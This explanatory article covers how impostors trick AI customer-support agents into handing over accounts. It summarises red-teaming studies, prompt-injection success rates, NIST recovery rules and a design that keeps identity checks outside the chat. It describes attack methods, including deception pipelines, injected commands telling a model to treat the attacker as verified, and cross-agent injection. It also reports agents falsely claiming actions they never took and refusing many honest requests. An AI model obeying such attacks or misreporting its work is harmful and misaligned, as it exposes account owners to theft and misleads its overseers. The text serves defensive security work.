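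The assistants rarely checked what the attacker told them. On the Chinese tasks, they verified about 14.5% of the claims that needed checking, and no model reached 32%. Checking more did not reliably help. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, yet attackers succeeded in 75.0% of its tasks, though in half of all tasks the relatives were unreachable or an accomplice answered for them. GPT-6 resisted attackers best while checking only 13.8% of claims, so it seems to have relied on general caution.

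Models also claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. An assistant might tell the attacker that it had called the police when it had used no tool. Over the 160 Chinese tasks, He and colleagues counted 54 such claims by GPT-6 and 287 by Google's Gemini 3.1. A support agent that made such claims could tell a customer that it had sent a warning to the address on file when it had not. Anyone reviewing the agent's conversations would have to check them against the logs.

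### A safety instruction that failed under prompt injection

The researchers also added a safety instruction to the prompts of two models. On the Chinese tasks, it cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. On the English tasks, the rate fell from 43.1% to 16.3%, so attackers still succeeded on about one task in six.

They then repeated the tests with prompt injection. The attacker typed commands straight into the conversation rather than hiding them in a document, combining the false story with orders to the model to disregard its rules. A prompt has no internal security boundary, so the safety instruction can make the model less likely to obey such commands but cannot block them.

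The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Model | Chinese, story only | Chinese, with injection | English, story only | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instruction | 0.6 | 45.0 | 16.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
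| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5 with safety instruction | 36.9 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Adding injection raised the rate from 0.6% to 45.0%. In English, the instruction made almost no difference once the attacker used injection. A company that had tested its instruction only against false stories in Chinese would have thought the problem nearly solved.

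Injected commands made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 harder to deceive. He and colleagues think the model recognised the commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. Resisting a false story and resisting injected commands therefore look like separate abilities, and a company has to test for both.

A model can also get a low score by refusing everybody. When real relatives made honest requests, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of them, and 55.0% with the safety instruction. Training worked better than instructions in this respect. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, it refused only 5.0% of honest requests, but attacks in Chinese still succeeded 38.8% of the time, down from 84.3%.

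These results apply only partly to account recovery. SEA's assistants guard one user's money and can be unhelpful to strangers, but a support agent guards many accounts and has to help strangers. The simulated applications had no second factors, attempt limits or payment delays, so the rates reflect the model's judgement without the safeguards a company could add. The researchers also did not test the newest models; their only Claude model was Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

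SEA also used only text, but customers send support desks photographs of cards and documents. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) found that adding other media to the attacks strengthened the deception. More checking and stronger safety instructions did not reliably protect the agents.

### Tests closer to a support desk

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) attacked customer-service agents that had written rules to follow in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. Their attacker, CRAFT, is a team of language models. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that stand in the way, a second plans a deception to get around them, a third lists true facts the customer should avoid mentioning, and a fourth talks to the agent. At a simulated airline, CRAFT got a GPT-4o agent to break the rules in 70.0% of attempts, for example by cancelling a ticket that did not qualify. Emotional manipulation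 worked in 50.0% of attempts, and a well-known general-purpose trick for overriding a model's rules in 35.0%. Without the model that planned the deception, CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6%.

In a simulated shop, the researchers added a rule that the agent must verify the customer before taking any sensitive action on their account, and gave it a tool for doing so. In a single attempt, CRAFT got agents to skip the check between 2.5% (GPT-4o) and 31.7% (Qwen2.5-70B) of the time. Within four attempts, the range was 6.7% to 46.7%. These agents did much better than the airline's, perhaps because the rule left less to interpret, but having the right rule did not reliably prevent them from skipping verification.

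Nakash and colleagues tried three defences, all changes to the text the agent saw. Repeating the relevant part of the policy before every reply helped most. Even so, CRAFT succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios within four attempts. The tests covered 50 scenarios and models that are now old, and the attacker could read the whole policy. Real impostors often can't read the policy, though they can learn much of it by asking what the company requires.

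Ordinary customer-service tests would have missed much of this, because their simulated customers are too polite. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias". When a simulated customer asked the GPT-4o shop agent for forbidden actions without using any strategy, the agent never broke the verification rule. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. This applies to simulated impostors too, since real ones may be more inventive or may give up sooner.

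*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to the Instagram case. Its support agent can look up accounts, verify customers, issue refunds and change email addresses. In one task, a caller claims that a manager has authorised a new email address. In another, an important customer demands an urgent refund without verification. In the third, an honest customer passes the check. Across 14 models, agents failed these tasks 4.0% of the time when working alone from a written request, and 16.9% when another model played the customer in a live conversation. In four related tasks, where agents held case files with protected personal details, the failure rate rose from 5.6% to 24.9%.

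A live conversation changes several things at once, and Aleksandrov and colleagues do not claim to know which matters most. Three tasks are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. The result is still useful because these three tasks were scored on the final state of the accounts, so a completed change would be detected even if the agent politely refused. The simulated refund tool apparently worked without verification and only recorded that verification was missing.

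Newer models were not always safer. Across the study's eight kinds of task, live attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-5 and 38.6% of the time against the older GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.6%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition on the online platform Gray Swan Arena, run with help from the UK AI Security Institute. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make agents break their rules. In one conversation, a competitor used only ordinary messages, over several turns, to talk a medical assistant into opening and disclosing another patient's records. The assistant's tool could evidently open records that did not belong to the person in the chat.

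In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a new channel. The agent, which had no history there to compare with, accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The paper suggests giving the agent the owner's permanent user ID, which an impostor cannot copy by changing a display name.

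### Prompt-injection figures in 2026

Developers publish some test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's cards report how often attackers hijack its models by prompt injection, and the rates depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports single-attempt rates before safeguards of 7.03% in coding and about 31% in a web browser. Safeguards cut the coding rate to 2.09%.

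Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, did much better. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, this test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the UK and US government AI institutes helped develop it.

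Progress has not been steady. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% for that model and about 18% for Opus 4.6 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The older Opus 4.5 scored 4.7% on a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tests were the same, Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

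Most of these figures concern indirect injection, in which an honest user's agent reads a hostile page or document. At a support desk, the user may be the attacker, and a lie about a lost phone contains no command for the model to detect. Opus 5's clean result in the browser is encouraging for a support agent that has to read attachments, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent should decide who owns an account.

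### How repetition raises a small failure rate

The arithmetic of repeated calls to a help desk applies to software agents too. If each try succeeds with probability q, and one result does not affect the next, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With GPT-5.4's best rate of 0.6% and 100 tries, this gives:

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

An attack that succeeds 0.6% of the time therefore has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. (This figure is unrelated to GPT-5.4's 45.0% score under injection.) The 0.6% comes from one success in 160 tasks, so the true rate could easily be different. If the tasks were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 3.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would run from about 10% to 97%.

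An impostor can easily make a hundred attempts by using a script to hold the conversations. Limiting each account to five attempts would protect a particular owner, but an impostor who will take any account could still reach a hundred by trying five times on each of 20 accounts.

In practice tries are not independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts:

| Test | One try | Repeated tries | Formula's prediction | Figures from |
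|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, injection | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, injection | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, injection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% | TechFeed |
| Qwen2.5-70B, "verify first" rule | 31.7% | 46.7% in 4 | 78% | Nakash and colleagues |
| Nine models, support-desk tasks | 5.4% | 13.0% in 5 | 24% | Aleksandrov and colleagues |

The reason is that a single-try rate averages easy and hard cases. If an agent always gives in in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average rate is 10%, and the formula gives a 65% chance of success within ten tries. But repeating each scenario ten times would still produce a success in only one scenario. The shop experiment came fairly close to this pattern. Qwen2.5-70B broke the verification rule in 38 of 120 runs, and all 38 were in 14 of the 30 scenarios.

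The test results are less reassuring than they seem, because a test repeats the same scenario, while an impostor can drop a story that fails and try another. An impostor can also learn from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Nakash and colleagues found that persistence worked even within one conversation, as agents that had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the attacker brought it up again. The attack usually ended when the agent refused firmly or openly recognized that the customer was acting in bad faith.

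### One weakness and many accounts

Suppose an impostor tries the same story on 1,000 accounts, and the story has a 0.6% chance of working. If a different worker judged it independently each time, the impostor would get about six accounts on average, and almost certainly at least one. If a single model handled every attempt and always reacted to the story in the same way, the impostor would have a 99.4% chance of getting nothing and a 0.6% chance of getting all 1,000 accounts.

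The average is six accounts in both cases, but the second company faces a small risk that an impostor's story opens every account. That risk grows if the impostor can try different stories. If each of 100 stories has an independent 0.6% chance of opening every account, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them will.

A model's output is partly random, so a story that works once may fail the next time. In the shop experiment, scenarios that worked at least once against Qwen2.5-70B worked in an average of 2.7 out of four runs. An impostor with a story that reliable would need only one or two conversations per account.

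When a weakness affects every conversation, a company can fix it everywhere within minutes by switching off a tool or changing its model, whereas retraining a help desk takes far longer. But the company has to notice the problem first, and Meta took six weeks to do so at Instagram.

### The case for trusting the models

The best argument for giving agents more power is that they are improving quickly. In browsers, the hijacking rate for Anthropic's agents fell from about 31% before safeguards to zero within a few model versions. Agents also do not tire, take bribes or skip a step when a queue builds up. Some human staff are easy to fool, since the Princeton researchers' assistants took over 39 of 50 phone accounts by calling carriers.

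Human help desks can do much better than that. For *Domijn* (2026), researchers phoned the customer services of companies that register domain names and tried to get into accounts, but never succeeded. Staff at one company could do nothing without a customer number, and staff at another asked for a redacted copy of an identity card. The callers were trying to find out what information each desk required and did not use their most persuasive story, so a skilled impostor might have done better. None of these studies gave human staff and language models the same tasks, so they don't show which are easier to deceive.

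A company can replay thousands of attacks against a model overnight, which it could never do with its staff. It needs to do this before every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, because a new version can be worse in some respects. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models.

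Retesting works only if the attacks stay difficult. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan's newer injection test replaced one on which Claude models had become nearly perfect. Even a test with no successful attacks can miss a real weakness. If attackers succeeded in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successes about one time in 20, and an impostor with 100 independent tries would have a 90% chance of getting through.

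Writing good attacks also takes people. When He and colleagues had language models design the tasks, the best set succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for tasks written by people. The machine-made attackers asked for too much money too soon and invented facts about the user. People needed about an hour to write each task, and a company that relies on automated attacks to save that time will probably overestimate its agent's safety.

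## What counts as proof of ownership: the NIST standard

Impostors can persuade support agents, so a company needs a definition of proof that doesn't depend on how convincing the customer sounds. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) defines such proof for the US government's online services. The volume, which NIST published in July 2025 as SP 800-63B-4, lists the evidence that can restore access to an account and how much each kind of account requires.

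Federal agencies must follow the standard, except in national security systems. Other organisations may adopt it voluntarily, so it did not bind Meta or Clorox. A private company that adopts it can seek certification from the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services. Kantara has published criteria for the new edition, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*.

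### Assurance levels

The standard sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels. At level 1, a password alone is enough. Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. Level 3 requires a password, PIN or biometric plus a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, such as the one in a hardware security key. Federal agencies must use at least level 2 wherever a service makes personal information available online.

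A second scale, also from 1 to 3, covers identity proofing, which means establishing who a person is from documents, records or biometric comparison. A tax agency needs to know that its user is a particular citizen, but a shop or a social network usually doesn't. Many owners of consumer accounts have therefore never gone through identity proofing, which limits how they can recover their accounts.

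### Four ways to recover an account

A saved recovery code is a random secret of at least 64 bits that the provider issues in advance, usually when the owner enrols. The owner prints it or writes it down and keeps it offline. The provider stores only a hash of it, as with a password. The code works once, and then the provider must replace it.

When someone asks for account recovery, the provider sends an issued recovery code to an address on file. The code must have at least six digits. It expires after ten minutes if sent by text or voice call, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States (30 days elsewhere). NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* bars providers from emailing login codes but exempts recovery codes, so a mailbox that is too weak to serve as a second factor can still help someone replace a lost one.

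A recovery contact is a trusted person the owner has named beforehand. The provider sends the code to the contact, who passes it on to the owner, and the code may stay valid for 24 hours longer to allow for this. Saxe would not let a manager carry an employee's recovery token, but a recovery contact does much the same thing. A friend can recognise the owner in ways a company can't, but a friend who is dishonest or has been fooled by an impostor could give the code to the wrong person. The standard therefore calls for providers to remind owners every year to review their list of contacts.

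The fourth method is to repeat identity proofing. The provider repeats the necessary steps, to the same standard as at enrolment, and confirms that the result matches the identity on the account. If it kept a good enough biometric sample or copy of the owner's document, it may compare the person with that instead.

All four methods depend on something the owner or provider set up before the request. Personal facts alone, such as a date of birth or a manager's name, would not be enough.

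### What each level requires

Temoshok and colleagues match the evidence to the strongest login the account supports:

| Account | What the person must provide |
|---|---|
| Level 1, without identity proofing | One recovery code: saved, issued or sent to a recovery contact |
| Level 2 | Two recovery codes obtained by different methods; or one recovery code and one working authenticator, such as the password; or repeated identity proofing, if the provider did it before |
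| Level 3, proofed at identity level 1 or 2 | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, proofed at identity level 3 | A biometric comparison with the sample that staff collected in person |

An "authenticator" is anything the owner uses to log in, such as a password, a phone or a security key.

A code sent by email and another sent by text would not satisfy the first option at level 2, because the rule requires different methods and both are issued codes. The Vodafone case, in which thieves used a mailbox to take over a phone number, is a good argument for that restriction.

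The second option is less demanding than it looks, because anyone who knows the password and can read a code in the owner's mailbox is allowed to replace the lost second factor. Many websites already accepted similar proof from Amft and colleagues. A company that follows the standard exactly therefore still relies heavily on its customers' email security.

### Guessing a six-digit code

A provider must disable an authenticator after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account, and the same limit applies to recovery codes. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an impostor who uses every attempt has this chance of guessing it:

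100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

Temoshok and colleagues describe the limit as a compromise. A lower one would stop more guesses but force more owners into recovery over typing mistakes. Agencies may set a lower limit, though Temoshok and colleagues advise allowing at least ten attempts for usability. A limit of ten would cut the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 100,000. A saved code is much harder to guess, since 64 bits allow about 18 quintillion values, and 100 attempts would have about a 1 in 184 quadrillion chance of success.

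The calculation assumes that requesting a new code doesn't restore the 100 attempts. NIST states this explicitly for login codes, but the recovery section refers to the general limit without repeating the point, so a careless programmer could restart the count with each new code. An impostor who asked a support agent to resend the code 100 times would then have about a 1% chance of guessing one. Resending a code is harmless as long as failed attempts are counted per account rather than per code.

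### Adding a new authenticator or address

Registering a new phone or key gives its holder a lasting way in, so the standard requires a login first. How strong that login must be depends on the account and on what the new authenticator will do:

required level = min(highest level the account supports, highest level at which the new authenticator will work)

Suppose an owner logs in with a password and an app, which is level 2, and wants to register a new phone for use at that level. Both terms are 2, so she must first log in with two factors. An impostor who has only bought the password therefore can't do what the payroll thieves in Okta's report did and register his own phone. The standard's security discussion adds the general principle that nobody should be able to use one kind of factor to obtain another. NIST also treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as adding an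 authenticator, so the change in the third Clorox call would have needed the same two-factor login.

The rule for recovery addresses is easier to misread because its protection depends on how the standard defines its terms. The provider must send a confirmation code to the new address and may register the address only after receiving the right code back. This catches typing errors but, as in the Instagram attack, doesn't show who owns the account. Only a "subscriber" may set up a recovery address. Someone who has yet to prove who they are is a "claimant" and becomes a subscriber by logging in.

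During recovery, the code goes to "a claimant-chosen address". In context, this means the claimant picks from the addresses the subscriber has already registered. A programmer who missed this could build a system that sends a code to any address typed into a chat, and believe it complied. The standard would be safer if it named the login level required to add a recovery address, as it does for adding an authenticator.

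### Notices to the owner

The provider must notify the owner, or someone the owner has designated, of every recovery and every new authenticator. It must support at least two notification addresses per account and send each notice to all of them except postal addresses. It must also send a letter after a level 3 recovery, or when the only other notification address is the one that received the recovery code. In the second case, an impostor who had broken into the mailbox could otherwise read the code and then delete the warning. Each notice must explain what to do if the recipient did not make the request.

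These rules help an owner discover a theft, but they don't give her time to stop it. NIST doesn't require a waiting period, so an impostor may be inside the account before the owner reads the notice, which will take days to arrive if it's a letter. The section on notices also doesn't cover changes to the notification addresses themselves, which a logged-in user should normally be able to make. An impostor could therefore redirect later warnings, unless the provider also wrote to the old address, as the FCC's older rules require of phone carriers.

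### Disabling a lost phone

The standard makes it much easier to disable an authenticator than to add one. An owner who reports a stolen phone should need only one factor, such as her password. The provider may instead check details it collected during identity proofing, or verify a contact address. Temoshok and colleagues justify this by arguing that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than disabling a good one by mistake.

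The same comparison supports letting a support agent suspend a phone on fairly weak evidence. An impostor who tricks the agent into doing so locks the owner out for a while but doesn't gain access to the account. A provider can also make the suspension temporary, so the owner can reverse it by logging in another way.

The argument holds only if the account still requires a second factor after the suspension. If the service falls back to the password alone, a request to disable a stolen phone is equivalent to the Clorox request. Even when a second factor is still required, a criminal could have a customer locked out and then call her, posing as the support desk. The service should therefore limit agents' power to suspend too, and notify the owner when they use it.

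### Talking to the provider's agent

Besides the four methods, the standard lets providers add "an application-specific method (e.g., interaction with a CSP agent)". A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that runs the accounts. The provider must base any such method on a risk analysis and document it. "Agent" probably meant a member of staff, since NIST elsewhere writes of "proofing agents" who meet people at a post office or at home, but the clause does not exclude software.

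The standard is less clear about what the agent may do. The requirements for each level are mandatory, and none of them lists a conversation with an agent as an alternative to codes or identity proofing. On a strict reading, an agent may guide the customer through recovery but can't waive the evidence. A looser reading would let a provider replace the codes with a conversation once it had written its risk analysis. The strict reading fits the mandatory wording better, although it gives the extra permission little practical effect. Providers who prefer the looser reading can also point out that NIST allows organisations to depart from its requirements if they document the deviation.

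The base volume of the same standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), mentions chatbots among the uses of AI in identity systems. Organisations must document such uses, disclose them to the services that rely on these systems, explain how they trained their models, share test results and assess the privacy risks. These requirements do not stop a provider from letting a chatbot decide who owns an account.

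The standard also sets no maximum error rate for an agent's judgement, though it does for some other kinds of proof. A biometric system used at login may wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the owner. The six-digit code happens to give the same figure. The best result for any model in the SEA tests, one successful attack in 160, was about 60 times worse, though the comparison is rough because SEA's attackers were trying hard. To be 95% confident that its agent met the one in 10,000 limit, a company would need to test it with about 30,000 varied attacks and see none succeed.

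It would also need to know how often real recoveries go wrong. NIST's recommended metrics include the number of recovery attempts and the overall fraud rate, but not a separate count of recoveries that gave an account to the wrong person.

The base volume requires organisations that use software to help settle users' complaints and disputes to have human staff available to override its decisions. This protects an owner whom the software has wrongly refused, but an impostor could also appeal and persuade the reviewer with weaker evidence. NIST requires organisations to guard the complaints process against identity fraud, which in practice should mean that the reviewer asks for the same quality of evidence as the software did.

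### Testing the rules on three requests

At Instagram, the impostor asked for a reset through an email address he had just supplied. Under the standard, the owner of an account with only a password needs one recovery code, which she can have saved on paper, receive at an address already on file or get from a recovery contact. A code sent to a new address doesn't count, no matter how politely the customer asks or how well she describes the account. An owner who has lost her old mailbox must first recover the account another way, then log in and add the new address. A support agent can explain these steps and start the process without deciding anything.

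The Clorox caller said he had no password and no working second factor. The employee's account was at least level 2, so under the NIST standard the caller would have needed two codes from different methods, or to repeat any identity proofing the company had done. If the employee had named the manager as a recovery contact in advance, she could have received a code and passed it on. Giving a manager's name, as Clorox's procedure required, proves much less than getting that manager to cooperate. If the caller had known the password, one recovery code would have been enough, so an impostor with a stolen password and access to the employee's mailbox could have passed.

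The hardest case is an owner who has forgotten her password and lost her phone, her saved codes and access to her email. She could still get a code through a recovery contact or by post. A shop that has delivered to her home for years may be able to send a code there if it registered the address for recovery before she asked. The posted code would be enough at level 1, but at level 2 she would need either a second code from a contact or identity proofing.

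If the account was never proofed, a passport can show that she is Maria Silva but not that the account is hers. Anyone could have typed that name when signing up, and the provider has no verified record linking the account to her. The standard offers her no ordinary way to recover the account. Providers can make such lockouts rarer by encouraging owners to register two authenticators and two recovery addresses while they can still log in, as Temoshok and colleagues recommend.

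### Document and face checks against deepfakes

For an account that went through identity proofing, the last resort is usually to check an identity document and a face. Someone recovering an account remotely photographs an identity card and takes a selfie or a short video, and software checks the card and compares the two faces. An impostor can hold up a photograph, a mask or a screen to the camera, which specialists call a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a false video straight into the software. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that imitates the person on a stolen driving licence.

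The distinction matters when a company buys a product. iProov (2026), which sells face verification, warns that a product can be certified for detecting presentation attacks and still have no resistance to injection. It reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740% in 2025, and welcomes a new European specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defences against them. iProov profits from this concern, and the growth figure doesn't show how many attacks there were or how many succeeded. The warning doesn't depend on that figure, because holding masks up to a camera can't test what happens when an attacker bypasses the camera.

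The 2025 edition covers both kinds of attack. According to iProov (2025), organisations that check people remotely and not in real time at identity level 2 must detect presentation attacks and analyse the images for signs of AI generation. For face checks at login, iProov also says providers "need" to check the camera and device, but the standard only recommends it.

Temoshok and colleagues are wary of biometrics even at login. A face is not a secret, since anyone can photograph it, so they allow a face check only alongside a physical device that the owner has registered. They also ban voice comparison, which rules out a phone agent that recognises customers by their voices. Testing should show that a biometric system accepts fewer than 7% of imitations. That would be a poor defence on its own. If each imitation had a 7% chance and the results were independent, ten attempts would succeed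 at least once about half the time:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

At login, the impostor would still need the owner's device. That protection is missing when someone repeats identity proofing because the device is lost, so the provider has to rely more on the identity document. The provider can check the document's details with the issuing authority or another reliable source, which could expose a forgery like the card Eric Council used. A genuine stolen licence would pass those checks, leaving the face comparison as the main obstacle.

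Remote checks are therefore reasonable for recovering a proofed account, with a delay and notices in case they fail, but they are weak grounds for handing over a valuable account within minutes. They should also run in software that controls the image capture, because a language model can't tell whether a picture uploaded to a chat is a photo of a real card, however convincing it looks. The reported fake selfie videos at Instagram suggest that impostors already submit fabricated images where the owner's face is public.

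### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has since begun to consider how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to them. The paper appeared in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project was still exploratory in late 2026. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for advanced AI.)

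NIST describes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. At a support desk, this would let a company record which agent changed an account and prevent a billing agent from resetting passwords. It would not establish whether the customer owns the account, so an agent with a verified identity could still send a reset link to an impostor.

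## Keeping the identity check outside the conversation

An agent can't send a reset link to an impostor if its tools never let it choose where the link goes. A company can go further and move the whole identity check out of the chat, so that even an impostor who convinces the agent still has to pass the check. The agent opens a recovery case, separate software checks the proof of identity, and the agent receives only the result.

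### How the checking service works

Suppose an online shop gives its support agent two functions. One opens a recovery case, and accepts only an account name and an action from a fixed list, such as "reset password". The other reports the status of a case. A recovery then runs like this:

1. The customer gives the agent her username and says what she needs, and the agent opens a case.
2. A checking service, which is a separate program with no language model in it, looks up the addresses on file and sends a link to one of them.
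3. The link opens the service's own page, where the customer supplies whatever proof the account requires.
4. If the proof is good enough, the service records an approval for that account and that action. The approval expires after ten minutes.
5. The customer chooses a new password on the same page. The account system looks for the approval in the service's records, changes the password and cancels the approval.
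6. The agent asks for the status and receives "passed", "failed" or "waiting".

The function that opens a case has no destination field, so the agent can't pass on a new email address even if it believes the customer's story. Where customers log in with an email address, the agent may use it to identify the account, but the link still goes to an address on file. The service should also return "waiting" for accounts that don't exist, to avoid revealing who has one.

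An impostor could open his own account at the shop and legitimately pass the identity check for it, but limiting the approval to one account stops him from using it on somebody else's. If he gets an owner to approve something that sounds minor, limiting the approval to one action stops him from using it to remove her second factor. The time limit stops him from collecting approvals now and using them next month.

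The account system itself has to look up the approval. If it relies on the agent's report that a customer has passed the identity check, the decision again depends on the chat.

### Four requests to the same agent

Suppose an account owner has forgotten her password but still has her mailbox and phone. She explains this to the agent, which opens a case and tells her to look for an email. She follows the link, enters a code from the app on her phone and chooses a new password. This takes about as long as using the ordinary "forgot password" page, but with help. If she had also lost the phone, the page would have let her use any other proof she had set up. The agent could have explained those options but could not have accepted her word in place of proof.

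An impostor gives the same username, says he has lost his phone, and asks the agent to use his new email address. The agent believes him and opens a case. The real owner gets a link she didn't ask for, and the impostor sees "waiting" until the case expires. If he tries again with a better story, the same thing happens. The service should limit how many cases anyone can open for one account, since an owner who receives 30 messages in an evening may start ignoring them, or approve one to make them stop.

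Another impostor uses prompt injection, typing commands that tell the model to ignore its instructions and treat him as verified. Even if the model follows them completely, he can only make it output a message saying he has passed, which has no effect because the account system doesn't read the chat, or open a case, which gets him no further than the story about the lost phone did. But he could also make it open cases for 1,000 other customers, sending each a puzzling email, so the shop needs an overall limit on new cases too.

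This design follows David C's advice to put the safeguards outside the model, which he considers "inherently confusable". He also passed on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger in a recovery chat has the same privileges as any website visitor, who can ask the shop to send the owner a reset message. The shop's agent can do the same and nothing more. Newer models are harder to hijack than those of 2025, but this design keeps the account safe even if every hijacking attempt succeeds.

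David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword a command in endless ways. He thinks monitoring is more useful. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. At the shop, a run of cases that expire without an answer would be worth investigating.

The agent must also be unable to use other agents' powers. Researchers at the security company AppOmni tested this on ServiceNow, a platform many large companies use for internal support. An employee with few privileges could hide instructions in a data field, and when a more privileged colleague's agent read the field, it could get other, more powerful agents to carry them out. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that this worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on.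 ServiceNow said the agents were working as designed and clarified its documentation. A shop gains little by limiting its support agent if that agent can pass requests to a billing agent with wider access.

The last impostor opens a case and then phones the account owner, claiming to work in the shop's fraud department. He tells her to expect a message and asks her to approve it. She does, which gives him access to her account even though the agent and the checking service both worked correctly.

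Okta's researchers reported attackers who do this to employees, and in May 2026 Microsoft described a similar break-in by a group it calls Storm-2949. Once an employee had approved the genuine prompt for a caller posing as IT support, the intruders removed the existing login methods and registered their own device (Painter, 2026, *What Okta and Microsoft's Approaches Tell Us About the Future of Identity Security*). In a related attack on Microsoft 365 accounts, criminals send fake requests to set up a passkey, a login key stored on a device. Employees who follow these requests authorise the attacker's access (Jadhav, 2026, *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises*).

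Painter recommends verifying the person rather than their access to a device or mailbox. He runs Nametag, which sells identity verification, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. This check would have made Storm-2949's attack harder, because the intruders would have needed the employee's face as well as an approval. They might have obtained both, since someone who approves a prompt for a caller claiming to be from IT may also look into a phone camera at the caller's request.

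The shop can make the trick harder by having the reset finish on the page the owner opened. Her approval then doesn't give access to whoever is in the chat. The impostor has to talk her into forwarding the link or choosing a password he dictates, which some owners will still do.

### The OpenID standard for approval on another device

Companies can use an existing standard for the separate check, usually known as CIBA. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes widely used login standards, finished it in September 2021. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives as its first example a call-centre agent who wants to authenticate a caller.

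The company's system sends the login provider something that identifies the customer, such as a username, phone number or account number. The provider finds the account, chooses how to reach the customer, and asks her to log in and approve the request on her own device, usually a phone. Her password and codes never go through the device the agent is using.

Meanwhile, the company's system receives a request number and can check for the result, by default every five seconds. Until the owner responds, each check returns a message that authorisation is pending. The system then receives either login tokens or an error showing that she refused or that the request expired. These results closely match the shop's "waiting", "passed" and "failed". The request number must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, works only for the system that made the request, and becomes invalid once that system has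 collected the tokens. In the standard's sample response, it expires after two minutes.

Fernandez and colleagues leave two useful protections optional. The first is a short message, such as a random code, that appears both in the conversation and on the owner's device. The owner can compare the two and avoid approving a stranger's request that arrives at the same moment. This doesn't protect an owner who is on the phone with an impostor, because the impostor can read the code aloud from his own chat window, and the match makes him more believable.

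A message that describes the action gives the account owner a better chance of spotting an impostor. She may hesitate at "Reset your password" if the caller has told her she is blocking a fraud. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital-identity scheme, requires companies to include a readable statement of purpose when they use CIBA to request identity details. For account recovery, the checking service should write this statement from the action recorded in the case. If the agent supplied the wording, an impostor could persuade it to describe a password reset as a security check.

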